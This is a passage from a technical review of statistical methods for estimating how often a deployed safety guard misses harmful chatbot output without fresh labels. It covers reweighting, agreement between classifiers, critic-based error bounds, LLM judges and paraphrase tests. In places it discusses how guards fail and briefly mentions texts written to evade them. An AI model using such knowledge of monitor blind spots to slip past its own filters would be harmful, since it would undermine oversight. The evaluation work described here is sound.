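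Rare harm also makes the separate version of ATC fragile. If a guard missed 4 of the 9,726 old comments it passed, the confidence level for passed texts must be set so that exactly 4 of these comments fall below it. The estimated FNR on machine text then depends on the confidence scores of the four least confident of these comments. A labelled set with many harmful comments avoids this, but its prevalence differs from that of the machine text, which brings back the previous problem.

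*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses another effect of rare classes. A classifier that saw few examples of a class in training tends to be underconfident about that class and overconfident about the common one. A single temperature for all texts can correct the overall average while widening the gap between the classes. Their tool, MOVAL, fits separate parameters for each class and combines several measures of confidence. On image classification under real shifts, it reduced estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods. Flühmann and colleagues, however, found no conclusive benefit from temperature scaling in preliminary experiments, whether they fitted one temperature or one per class. A deployer can easily compare both on held-out human comments, but the result may not hold on machine text.

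### Reweighting the old labels

Under covariate shift, the old labels are still valid, but the deployer needs to count them in the proportions of the new mix of texts. Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), from Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, does this in four steps:

1. Train a source-or-target classifier on both sets of texts. Its output $h(x)$ is the probability that text $x$ comes from the target data.
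2. Turn this into a weight for each of the $n_s$ old comments, given $n_t$ machine texts:

$$w(x)=\frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}$$

3. Fit a new calibration curve to the old labels, counting each comment $w$ times.
4. Read off a recalibrated score for each machine text, and add up these scores as in the plain method.

In the earlier example, 75 of 100 old comments with a score of 0.7 were misspelled insults and 25 were blunt remarks. The harmful share was 90% among the insults and 10% among the remarks. Among machine texts with that score, 25% are insults and 75% are remarks, so each old insult should get a weight of 1/3 and each old remark a weight of 3. The weighted number of harmful comments is then 67.5 × 1/3 + 2.5 × 3, or 30 out of 100. PAPE would recalibrate the score of 0.7 to 0.3, which is correct.

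The verdicts stay the same, because PAPE uses the recalibrated scores only for estimation. Białek and colleagues prove that its error in estimating accuracy or precision is at most the remaining calibration error on the relevant texts. The 900/100 example shows the limits of this guarantee. When 6% of the low-scoring texts are harmful, the calibration error is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points, and the estimated accuracy is off by exactly that much (97.7% instead of 94.1%). The estimated FNR is off by 20 points. The guarantee doesn't cover the FNR, because its denominator, the number of harmful texts, is itself an estimate.

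Białek and colleagues compared methods on US census data, with tasks such as predicting income or employment. They used 959 combinations of dataset and classifier, and estimated performance separately for each batch of 2,000 records. The table gives average errors as multiples of the variation expected by chance between batches of that size. If performance hadn't changed, reusing the old performance figure would give an error of about 0.8.

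| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| Scores calibrated on old data | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Weighted count of old errors | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

PAPE gave the most accurate estimates throughout, and its lead was larger when performance had changed a lot. ATC and DoC estimated accuracy well, but their estimates of F1 were worse than assuming no change. Calibrating on the old data and adding up the scores did nearly as well as PAPE.

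Weighting can also do badly on tabular data. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) simulated shifts in a few features and found that weighting with a classifier that separates source from target data did poorly when performance changed a lot. So did both versions of SEES, the method for sparse joint shift.

### Why the weights collapse on machine text

Human and machine text differ more than census records from consecutive years do, so a source-or-target classifier can separate the two kinds of text almost perfectly. It then gives nearly every old comment a probability close to 0 of being machine-written, and therefore a weight close to 0. The few old comments that look machine-written get very large weights.

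Suppose the deployer has 10,000 old comments and as many machine texts. The classifier gives 9,990 of the comments a probability of 0.001, which is a weight of about 0.001, and the other ten a probability of 0.9, which is a weight of 9. Those ten comments then carry 90% of the total weight. A standard measure of how much data remains is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}\approx\frac{100^2}{810}\approx 12$$

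The deployer has labels for 10,000 comments, but the estimate is only about as precise as one based on 12. If 1% of the old comments are harmful, the ten that most influence the estimate probably include no harmful ones. The recalibrated scores would then be close to zero, and the estimate would show almost no misses.

When the classifier separates the two sets perfectly, all the weights are zero and no estimate is possible. Białek and colleagues acknowledge that weights are undefined for new data unlike anything in the old data, and that PAPE works best with few features. The average weight is a useful check because it should be about 1 if the old comments cover every kind of machine text. In the example it is 0.01, which suggests that only about 1% of the machine texts have a counterpart among the comments.

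A weaker source-or-target classifier can make the weights less extreme, but if it can't tell the texts apart, all weights are close to 1 and the method returns the old calibration curve. A better option is to leave out style and weight the comments only by features that both sets share, such as topic. This corrects for a chatbot that talks more about medicine and less about politics. But it assumes that within each topic, machine and human texts with the same score are equally likely to be harmful, and the deployer wanted to find out whether that is true.

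*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) checks for samples that are too far from the training data for the classifier's confidence to be trusted. If a guard was trained on comments, this check might exclude most machine-written text, much as the detector of unfamiliar text did with harmless Swahili.

### Estimating the calibration error itself

The same two assumptions, label shift and covariate shift, also allow a deployer to estimate how badly calibrated the guard is on machine text. Under label shift, one reweights the old texts by class. If a range of scores contains $H$ old harmful texts and $G$ old harmless ones, the harmful share of machine texts in that range is

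$$\hat c=\frac{w_1H}{w_1H+w_0G}$$

where $w_1$ and $w_0$ are each class's new share divided by its old share, which the label-shift methods estimate. Comparing $\hat c$ with the average score in each range gives an estimated calibration error.

For the guard with two scores, the label-shift assumption implied that prevalence had fallen from 50% to 12.5%. Harmful texts therefore get a weight of 0.25 and harmless texts a weight of 1.75. After reweighting, 56% of texts that score 0.9 and 1.6% of texts that score 0.1 are harmful, so the estimated calibration error is 13.5%. Assuming a stable calibration curve instead gives an estimate of zero.

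*Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) developed an estimator of this kind. Popordanoska and colleagues built on it in LaSCal (2024), a recalibration method that picks the temperature with the lowest estimated calibration error. Moreo compared four recalibration methods on ten tabular datasets with simulated label shift, and LaSCal was the best by a wide margin. For a guard with two classes, though, the odds correction from the label-shift methods suits a change in prevalence better, because a temperature can't shift all the scores in one direction. In a simulation where prevalence rose from 50% to 80%, *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) found that correcting with estimated class weights worked almost as well as correcting with the true ones.

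Under covariate shift, one weights each old text by $w(x)$, as in PAPE. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves that the average loss $\ell$ on the new data, for example the squared gap between score $s$ and label $y$, equals a weighted average on the old data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\ell(s,y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[w(x)\,\ell(s,y)\right]$$

*Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses such weights to compute an upper bound on the new calibration error, then recalibrates the classifier to minimize that bound. Both methods need a good estimate of $w(x)$, so they fail as PAPE does when human and machine texts are easy to tell apart.

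Moreo's results on text are discouraging even for milder shifts. He fine-tuned three language models to classify film or business reviews as positive or negative, and applied each to reviews from a different site. None of the four specialised recalibration methods beat Platt scaling overall, even though Platt scaling uses only the old labels and ignores the shift. Three of them helped consistently when the classifier was trained on business reviews and applied to film reviews, which was probably the largest shift. A simple adaptation of DoC, which estimates accuracy separately for each range of scores, had one of the lowest errors overall. Half the reviews in each dataset were positive, so the results don't show how well any of these methods would work for a class as rare as harmful text.

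### When the guard is confidently wrong

Liu and colleagues found that most current guards are overconfident. The more confident a guard is that harmful texts are safe, the more its scores underestimate the number it misses. If it gives a coded insult a score of 0.001, for example, the insult adds only a thousandth of a miss to the estimate.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) showed how large the gap can become. They trained simple toxicity classifiers on embeddings of 10,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset, half of them toxic. They then added noise to the embeddings of the test comments to imitate a company updating its embedding model but keeping the old classifier.

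| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 85% | 50% |
| Average confidence | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Expected calibration error | 1.2% | 22.6% |

After the change, the AUROC was no better than guessing and accuracy was 51.7%, but average confidence had fallen by only 14%. The classifier made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. According to Sahoo and colleagues, the noise pushes raw scores across the boundary between toxic and harmless without leaving them closer to it, so the classifier makes these errors with about as much confidence as it had before.

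The methods in this section would have failed to estimate accuracy correctly here. Average confidence implies an accuracy of 73%, about 21 points too high. DoC gives nearly the same figure because the classifier was well calibrated at the start, leaving no overconfidence to subtract. However, Sahoo and colleagues go too far in arguing that monitoring average confidence can't reliably reveal such a failure. With 2,000 test comments, a drop from 0.85 to 0.73 is far larger than chance would produce, so any shift test would detect it. An operator would know something had changed but would greatly underestimate the loss of accuracy.

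The experiment is also weak evidence of how often guards fail this way. All the comments were human-written, and Sahoo and colleagues warn that their noise may not resemble a real model update. They say the critical amount of noise rotates the embedding by about 1 degree, but their formula for random noise adds it separately to each of roughly 900 dimensions, which would rotate the embedding by about 30 degrees. A real update might do much less damage, or damage of a different kind. A guard that takes the text itself as input, like Llama Guard or Detoxify, doesn't depend on another model's embeddings.

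### What a deployer can still use

Nobody should take separate estimates of the FNR and FPR at face value, but they are useful for testing how much a small calibration error would matter. Suppose the deployer in the 900/100 example has promised an FNR of no more than 20%. The estimate of 16% meets that target, but the true FNR would exceed 20% if 2.7% of the low-scoring texts were harmful instead of 2%. The deployer can compare this 0.7-point margin with the guard's calibration errors on different groups of old comments. If the harmful share of low-scoring comments already varies by more than that from one news site or topic to another, the estimate gives no assurance about machine text. The problem would be hard to see in an estimate of overall accuracy, which would fall only from 97.7% to about 97.1%.

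Confidence can also help rank generators or topics by risk. The error estimates don't have to be accurate, as long as they are wrong by a similar factor everywhere. If a guard's scores imply 4 misses per 1,000 answers about cooking and 12 per 1,000 about politics, and the true numbers are three times as high for both, politics is still the topic to check first.

Garg and colleagues' image experiments give this some support. Across many altered versions of the same images, ATC's estimates were close to the true accuracies, so they would have ranked most versions roughly correctly. But for a given DoC estimate, true accuracy depended on whether the images showed familiar or new subtypes. Rankings are therefore more reliable when the changes being compared are similar in kind.

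Ranking topics within one chatbot's output is safer than ranking chatbots. Llama Guard was much better calibrated on responses from Llama 2 than on those from Solar, so the same confidence doesn't correspond to the same error rate for both models. Even within one chatbot, a topic with its own coded language can look safe because the guard misses the harm in it, so some of the topics at the bottom of the list should be checked too.

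## Comparing the guard with other classifiers

A second classifier might reveal texts that the guard misclassifies with high confidence, which the guard's own confidence can't reveal. The deployer needs no labels to run both classifiers on the same machine-written texts and count how often their verdicts differ.

### What disagreement proves

If every text is either harmful or harmless, exactly one of two classifiers is wrong whenever their verdicts differ. Call their error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, the share of texts on which they differ $d$, and the share that both get wrong $b$. Then

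$$e_1+e_2=d+2b$$

If the two classifiers differ on 12% of texts, their error rates add up to at least 12%, so at least one of them is wrong on 6% or more. This holds for any kind of shift. But the disagreement rate doesn't show which classifier is worse or how many texts both get wrong. If both pass a new coded insult, for example, they make more shared errors but disagree no more often.

Knowing a second classifier's error rate $e_2$ narrows the range for the guard's error rate, which can't differ from the rate $d$ at which the two classifiers disagree by more than $e_2$. For example, if the second classifier is wrong on at most 3% of the machine texts and the two disagree on 12%, the guard's error rate is between 9% and 15%.

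When harmful texts are rare, false alarms cause most of the disagreement between two guards. Suppose each guard has an FNR of 4% and an FPR of 1.8%, and they make their errors independently. On 10,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful, they differ on about 358, and about 350 of those are harmless. If one guard's FNR rises to 20%, the total rises only to about 372, an increase that chance could easily produce.

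Models can agree on a wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined 265,000 answers that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models gave to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 attempts per question. When the largest model gave the same answer to a science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. In a smaller, exploratory comparison, OpenAI's models and two of three Anthropic models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would produce. None of these models was working as a guard, but the result is a reason to doubt that buying models from two companies guarantees independent errors.

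### Agreement-on-the-line

With several classifiers, agreement rates can provide an estimate of accuracy. For many kinds of shift, if one plots a set of models by their accuracy on old and new data, the points lie close to a straight line. Drawing that line requires new labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that in these cases the agreement rates between pairs of neural networks lie on almost the same line:

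$$\begin{aligned}\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{new}})&=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{old}})+b\\ \Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}})&=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{old}})+b\end{aligned}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the line's slope and intercept, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ makes the points fit a line better. Suppose one pair of classifiers agreed on 90% of old comments and agrees on 82% of machine texts, while another pair's agreement falls from 95% to 89%. On the line through these two points, a guard with 97% accuracy on old comments has about 92% accuracy on machine text.

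A more accurate version also uses the guard's agreement with each of the other models on the new data, and needs at least three models. On seven of eight image datasets where the points formed a line, its average error was between 0.3 and 2.1 percentage points. On tissue scans from different hospitals, where the points didn't form a line, its average error was 5.5 percentage points.

The deployer can check without labels whether the agreement rates form a line, and a poor fit is a reason not to trust the estimate. A good fit is less informative, because the classifiers may all make the same mistake. If every classifier in the set misses the same coded insult, their agreement rates don't change, all the points lie on the diagonal, and the estimated accuracy stays as high as before.

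*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested the method on language models. Copies of one model that differed only in the order or portion of the training data they saw agreed too often on new data, so their agreement line was too close to the diagonal. The agreement line matched the accuracy line when each copy started training with a different random final layer, or when the set mixed models such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. On one shift in text classification, the method's estimates were off by 2% to 3% of the true accuracy, compared with 6.3% for Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). The method was unreliable for models that had not been trained on the task, which is a reason not to use a handful of general chatbots as the comparison set.

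A simpler method uses the agreement rate itself as the estimate of accuracy. In theory, this requires the models to be calibrated as a group. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that agreement still ranked performance nearly correctly on two sets of shifted images where calibration had failed. But the accuracy estimates can still be wrong, and in Baek and colleagues' tests they were off by 2.6 to 9 points.

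All these figures are for overall accuracy, which barely reflects misses when harm is rare. Calculating agreement on harmful texts alone requires knowing which texts are harmful.

### An upper limit from a trained critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for a safe upper limit on the error rate instead of a best guess. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the guard on old texts and disagree with it on new ones as much as possible. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference between the two rates:

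$$\Delta=\text{disagreement}_{\text{new}}-\text{disagreement}_{\text{old}}$$

If the critic's verdicts were the true labels, the guard's error rate would have risen by exactly $\Delta$. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the true labels are no worse for the guard than the critic's verdicts. With $n_s$ old and $n_t$ new texts, it then follows with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}\le\text{error}_{\text{old}}+\hat\Delta+\sqrt{\frac{(n_s+4n_t)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_s n_t}}$$

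Suppose a guard was wrong on 3% of old comments, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old comments and 9% of machine texts. With 10,000 texts of each kind and $\delta=0.01$, the limit is 3% + (9% − 2%) + 3.4%, or 13.4%.

Rosenfeld and Garg compared the limit with confidence-based estimates on 11 image datasets. The critic could use either the classifier's internal features or only its final outputs.

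| Method | True error no higher than estimated | Average distance from true error |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12% of cases | 10.6 points |
| Difference of confidences | 17% | 10.5 points |
| ATC | 30% | 6.7 points |
| Critic using outputs | 99% | 15.0 points |
| Critic using internal features | 100% | 28.1 points |

The limit almost always held, but it was loose. It is hardly any use for detecting misses when harm is rare, because missing every harmful text in a stream where 1% of texts are harmful adds only one percentage point to the guard's error rate. Shrinking the sampling term alone to 0.1 points would take about 11.5 million texts of each kind.

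Human and machine text also differ too much for a critic that sees the guard's internal features to give a useful limit. If those features show whether a person or a machine wrote a text, the critic can copy the guard's verdicts on human comments and flag every machine text. For a guard that passes 97% of machine texts, the limit on the error rate would then be close to 100%. A critic that sees only the guard's single score can do little more than apply another threshold to it. It can't separate a coded insult from harmless texts with the same score, so the true labels may disagree with the guard more often than the critic does, which would make the limit too low.

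Rosenfeld and Garg expected their assumption to fail for classifiers trained to form similar internal representations of old and new data. For these classifiers, the error limit calculated from the outputs held in only 75% of cases. Training a guard to ignore machine style could cause the same problem.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a flaw in how earlier work trained the critic. With more than two classes, even perfect training may not produce the critic that disagrees most, which makes the limit look tighter than it is. Guards with two classes aren't affected. But when Marchant and colleagues repeated the experiments, the limit failed more often than its guarantee allows at small values of $\delta$, even with their corrected training method. This may be partly because they included the kind of classifiers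 that Rosenfeld and Garg had warned about.

### Trained disagreement as a shift test

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, use a similar idea to decide whether a shift is likely to matter. If the guard's training data settle how to classify the new texts, another classifier trained on the same data should find it hard to disagree there. For a guard with two classes, the test works as follows:

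1. Train a new classifier on the old labelled data plus the new batch, giving each text in the batch the opposite of the guard's verdict. The whole batch together counts for less than one old text, so the classifier learns to disagree only where this costs nothing on the old data.
2. Remove the texts on which it disagrees with the guard, and train another classifier on the rest, up to five in all. Record the total share of the batch removed.
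3. Repeat the procedure about 100 times on equally large batches of old texts that the guard hasn't seen.
4. Raise an alarm if the share for the new batch is higher than in 95% of those runs.

A variant that compares how uncertain the combined classifiers are about each item detected shifts with very little data. The table's test on outputs is black-box shift detection.

| Data | 10 items: trained disagreement | 10 items: test on outputs | 50 items: trained disagreement | 50 items: test on outputs |
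|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-collected everyday images | 35% | 7% | 92% | 12% |
| Tissue scans from other hospitals | 97% | 16% | 100% | 87% |
| Heart-disease records from abroad | 45% | 13% | 100% | 46% |

Accuracy had fallen in all three cases, so the experiments don't measure how often the test raises an alarm over a harmless shift. Such false alarms are the main worry with machine text, because a new classifier can learn to reverse the guard's label whenever a text looks machine-written, without doing worse on human comments. The test would then raise an alarm even if the guard worked as well as ever. Ginsberg and colleagues report a similar result for a model trained on photographs of light-skinned celebrities. The test quickly raised an alarm when they gave it photographs of other people, and they warn that it is very sensitive to any difference between two sets of data. The test also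 requires the guard's training data and training method, which Perspective's users don't have.

### Recovering error rates from three classifiers

Verdicts from three classifiers are enough to estimate the FNR and FPR themselves, without any old labels, if the classifiers' errors are independent given the label. Among harmful texts, one classifier's miss must not change how likely another is to miss, and the same must hold for false alarms among harmless texts. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, trace the idea to Dawid and Skene (1979), who inferred hidden labels from patterns of verdicts.

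The method needs three classifiers to have as many equations as unknowns. Three classifiers can produce eight patterns of flags, whose shares add up to 100%, so seven shares are independent and each gives one equation. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence and each classifier's FNR and FPR. Two classifiers give only three equations for five unknowns.

Let $r_i$ be the flag rate of classifier $i$, and let $q_i=1-\text{FNR}_i-\text{FPR}_i$, the gap between how often it flags harmful and harmless texts. For each pair, take the share of texts that both flag and subtract $r_ir_j$. If errors are independent given the label, this covariance is

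$$c_{ij}=\pi(1-\pi)\,q_iq_j$$

One more equation comes from all three verdicts. With $f_i=1$ for a flag and 0 otherwise, the average of $(f_1-r_1)(f_2-r_2)(f_3-r_3)$ is

$$c_{123}=\pi(1-\pi)(1-2\pi)\,q_1q_2q_3$$

The deployer can calculate every $c$ from the verdicts and then solve for the unknowns:

$$\begin{aligned}\frac{(1-2\pi)^2}{\pi(1-\pi)}&=\frac{c_{123}^2}{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}}\\ q_1&=\sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{\pi(1-\pi)\,c_{23}}}\\ \text{FPR}_1&=r_1-\pi q_1\\ \text{FNR}_1&=1-r_1-(1-\pi)q_1\end{aligned}$$

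Suppose each classifier flags 2,400 of 10,000 machine texts, each pair jointly flags 1,360, and all three flag 1,032. Each $c_{ij}$ is then 0.0784 and $c_{123}$ is 0.0329, so the right-hand side of the prevalence equation is 2.25. This gives a prevalence of 20%, and each classifier has an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 10%.

The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which the harmful and harmless labels are swapped. To rule it out, the deployer has to assume that the classifiers flag harmful texts more often than harmless ones. Steinhardt and Liang extend the method to error measures based on scores, and show that the method needs more data when one class is rare or the classifiers barely separate the classes.

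The independence assumption is the weakest, because some harmful texts are harder to recognise than others. Every guard catches blunt insults, but most miss subtle ones. The table shows what the equations give in three cases, assuming unlimited data.

| How the errors are related | True prevalence | Estimated prevalence | Guard's true FNR | Guard's estimated FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
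| The guard and one other share most misses | 20% | 16% | 20% | 4% |
| All three share a blind spot | 30% | 20% | 43% | 20% |

In the second row, the guard and one other classifier miss the same 15% of harmful texts. If their errors were independent, they would both miss only 4%. This extra agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. The third classifier, whose errors are independent of theirs, looks less accurate than it is, with an estimated FPR of 13% instead of 10%.

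In the last row, 1,000 of the 8,000 supposedly harmless texts in the worked example contain a coded insult, and all three classifiers treat them like any harmless text. The verdicts are the same as in the first row, so nothing in the data could reveal that the estimated prevalence is too low. Shared false alarms inflate the estimate, which roughly doubles if 1% of texts are harmful and all three classifiers also flag another 1% because of harmless swearing.

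Steinhardt and Liang offer a partial remedy when errors aren't independent within "harmful" as a whole. Errors may still be independent within narrower groups, such as threats and insults. The method can then estimate error rates for each group separately, provided the classifiers' outputs distinguish the groups. It can't do this for a group that every classifier treats as harmless, because the outputs don't separate that group from harmless text.

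### A language model as the reference

A deployer can also have a large language model label the texts and compare the guard with those labels. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as a judge in their reproduction of HateBench. Measured against human labels on the original texts, its FPR was about 18% and its FNR about 8%. It was wrong about 13% of the time when choosing between hateful and harmless, so the rate at which a guard disagrees with it could differ from the guard's overall error rate by up to about 13 points in either direction.

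Known error rates allow a correction, which is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to the judge instead of the guard. If the judge calls $J$ of $n$ texts harmful, the estimated number of harmful texts is

$$\hat H=\frac{J-\text{FPR}_{\text{judge}}\,n}{1-\text{FNR}_{\text{judge}}-\text{FPR}_{\text{judge}}}$$

The deployer applies this correction separately to the texts the guard passed and the texts it flagged. Suppose a guard passes 8,500 of 10,000 texts, including 500 harmful ones, and flags 1,500, including 1,200 harmful ones. Its true FNR is 29%. A judge with an FPR of 18% and an FNR of 8% would call 1,900 of the passed texts and 1,158 of the flagged texts harmful. Taking the judge's labels at face value would put the guard's FNR at 62%. The correction recovers the true counts of harmful texts, since (1,900 − 1,530) / 0.74 = 500 and (1,158 − 270) / 0.74 = 1,200.

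This works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the deployer's texts as on the texts used to measure them, which is the label-shift assumption applied to the judge. If the judge's FPR on the passed texts were 15%, the guard's corrected FNR would be 13% instead of 29%. Becker and colleagues' results give little reason to expect the judge's error rates to stay the same. Its error rate varied widely between generators, and its F1 ranged from 0.754 on texts about Asian people to 0.959 on texts about Christians. They also had people label 900 of the newly generated outputs. If refusals count as harmless, the judge's FPR on those outputs is about 9%, half the earlier figure. The original set contained no refusals, which are probably easy to recognise as harmless.

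The correction also assumes that the judge and the guard miss different texts. If the judge missed half of the 500 harmful texts that the guard passed, the corrected FNR would be only 15%.

At a prevalence of 1%, a sample of 10,000 texts would contain 100 harmful ones, and this judge would wrongly call about 1,760 of the other 9,900 harmful. An error of one percentage point in its assumed FPR would be as large as the prevalence itself. A deployer would need a judge with a far lower FPR, and human labels on the same chatbot's output to measure that rate.

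### Choosing the second classifier

Comparing the guard with a second classifier helps most when the second one catches what the guard misses. For a guard trained on human comments, the best choice is therefore a classifier that other people trained on machine text, using different data and annotators. Lin and colleagues' experiment with chatbot prompts shows how much training data can matter, although people wrote those prompts. Their model's detection rate for toxic prompts was almost 50 percentage points higher when it was trained on chatbot prompts than when it was trained on Jigsaw's comments. The two versions must therefore have disagreed on nearly half of the toxic prompts, if not more, whereas two guards trained on Jigsaw's comments might both have missed most of them.

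A different architecture may matter less. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compared safety classifiers' scores to catch texts written to evade one of them. It found no strong evidence that differences in architecture made the comparison work, but with only four models, it couldn't rule out an effect. When both classifiers already judged the content harmful, the comparison detected only 1 of 50 such texts.

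Before relying on a second classifier, a deployer can use the old labelled comments to count how many harmful ones both classifiers miss. If each misses 20% and both miss 15%, most of the guard's misses won't show up as disagreements. An overlap near 4%, the rate expected if the misses were independent, is more encouraging. But the overlap could still be larger on machine text, especially if the chatbot's developer filtered its output with a similar classifier.

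## Rewriting old labelled comments as machine text

A language model can rewrite old labelled comments to produce machine text for testing the guard without new human labels. Each rewrite keeps its original's label, and the guard scores both versions. The two versions should differ only in wording, so the share of harmful texts stays the same and any change in the error rates comes from how the guard reacts to the new wording. This gives an FNR and an FPR on machine text, provided that harmful comments are still harmful after rewriting. The method is more direct than comparing two classifiers, which doesn't show how often the guard is wrong because both can miss the same texts.

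### The paired test

1. Choose harmful and harmless comments in similar numbers, spread over several topics.
2. Have the deployed model rewrite each comment, with an instruction to keep its meaning and tone.
3. Remove refusals and failed rewrites, together with their originals.
4. Score both versions with the same guard at the same threshold.
5. Within each class, count the pairs whose verdict changed, separately for each direction.

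It is best to score the original and rewritten comments at the same time. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) used Claude Haiku to label news comments as toxic or not. When they ran the same comments again later, 2.4% of the verdicts changed, so they scored each edited comment in the same batch as its original, in shuffled order.

This example uses rounded numbers from Zhang and Ren's paraphrasing experiment. Of 4,000 posts, 2,000 are harmful. After paraphrasing, the FNR rises from 4% to 30% and the FPR from 1.8% to 1.9%. Zhang and Ren give only totals, so the numbers of changes in each direction are invented.

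| Verdict on original → rewrite | Harmful posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged → flagged | 1,380 | 22 |
| Flagged → passed | 540 | 14 |
| Passed → flagged | 20 | 16 |
| Passed → passed | 60 | 1,948 |

McNemar's test uses only the pairs whose verdict changed. If rewriting made no difference to the error rate, changes in the two directions would be about equally common. With $b$ pairs going from flagged to passed and $c$ from passed to flagged, the test statistic is

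$$X^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The threshold for significance at the 0.05 level is again 3.84. (With fewer than about 25 changed pairs, an exact binomial test is safer.) For $n$ harmful posts, the change in the FNR and its approximate 95% interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For harmless posts, the change in the FPR is $(c-b)/n$, with the same margin. In the example, $X^2$ is 483 for harmful posts, and the FNR has risen by 26 points, with an interval from 24 to 28. For harmless posts, $X^2$ is 0.13, and the FPR has risen by 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 0.6.

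The deployer decides how many harmful comments to include, so it doesn't matter that harm is rare in the chatbot's output. Even 200 harmful comments with the same proportions would give an interval from about 20 to 32 points.

Rewriting can also show which feature of a text causes the errors. Yue and Vance suspected that the word "you" was leading Haiku to flag non-toxic comments, so they replaced every "you" with "they" or "them" in a sample of about 60,000 comments. Haiku's FPR fell from 18.8% to 15.8%, but its FNR rose from 35.0% to 39.3%.

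Yue and Vance tested whether rewriting itself affected the results by having a second model paraphrase some clearly non-toxic replies, once keeping the word "you" and once removing it. Haiku flagged 28.4% of the originals and 26.7% of the paraphrases that kept "you", so paraphrasing alone had little effect. It flagged 18.1% of the paraphrases without "you". A deployer could run the same kind of control for other features of chatbot text, such as bullet points or a formal tone.

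### Which model should rewrite the comments

The result depends on the rewriting model. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, had three models paraphrase true and false news about COVID-19. A detector based on BERT, an older language model, correctly classified 93.0% of the human-written items, 92.2% of GPT's paraphrases, 90.2% of Llama's and 87.7% of those from Pegasus, an older paraphraser. On a second dataset, of politicians' statements, paraphrasing had no consistent effect. Zhang and Ren also used an older paraphraser, so a current chatbot might raise the FNR by much less than 26 points, or by more.

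The obvious choice for rewriting the comments is the model that the deployer uses, with its normal settings. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) concludes that a paraphrase reflects the model that wrote it more than the author of the original. But a rewritten comment still may not resemble what the model writes unprompted. In the same paper, a detector of machine text gave human documents an average score of −0.24 and machine documents 4.56. Paraphrases of the human documents averaged −1.68, further from the machine documents than the originals were, although elsewhere in the paper paraphrasing made text look more machine-like.

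The models compared in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) also gave responses about three times as long as people's, with less varied vocabulary. But a rewritten comment usually stays about as long as the original.

### Rewriting can remove the harm

The method assumes that a harmful comment is still harmful after rewriting. Zhang and Ren check this by requiring a similarity score above 0.8, but that is too loose to confirm it, because the paraphrase that left out the sentences about loneliness scored 0.91.

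High similarity does not show that a text is still harmful. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, trained a model to remove toxicity from text. A classifier judged 96% of its rewrites to be non-toxic, but their average similarity to the toxic originals was 0.85. The two teams may have measured similarity with different models, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a threshold of 0.8 could let through many texts that are no longer harmful.

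Models also soften text without being told to. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase sentences containing slurs and slang, with no other instructions. Ten linguists sorted the originals and paraphrases into four categories without knowing which were which. After paraphrasing, 37.9% of the derogatory sentences were still derogatory, and 58.9% had become informal or polite. Of the taboo sentences (those with obscene or forbidden words), 15.6% stayed taboo.

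Some of these changes could be due to inconsistent ratings, but inconsistency alone should move about as many sentences up the scale as down. Ferrara and colleagues checked this with Bowker's test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two categories, and found a clear shift towards milder language. A sentence in a milder category can still be harmful, since people can insult a group politely. But when such a model rewrites hate speech, many of the original labels will probably no longer apply.

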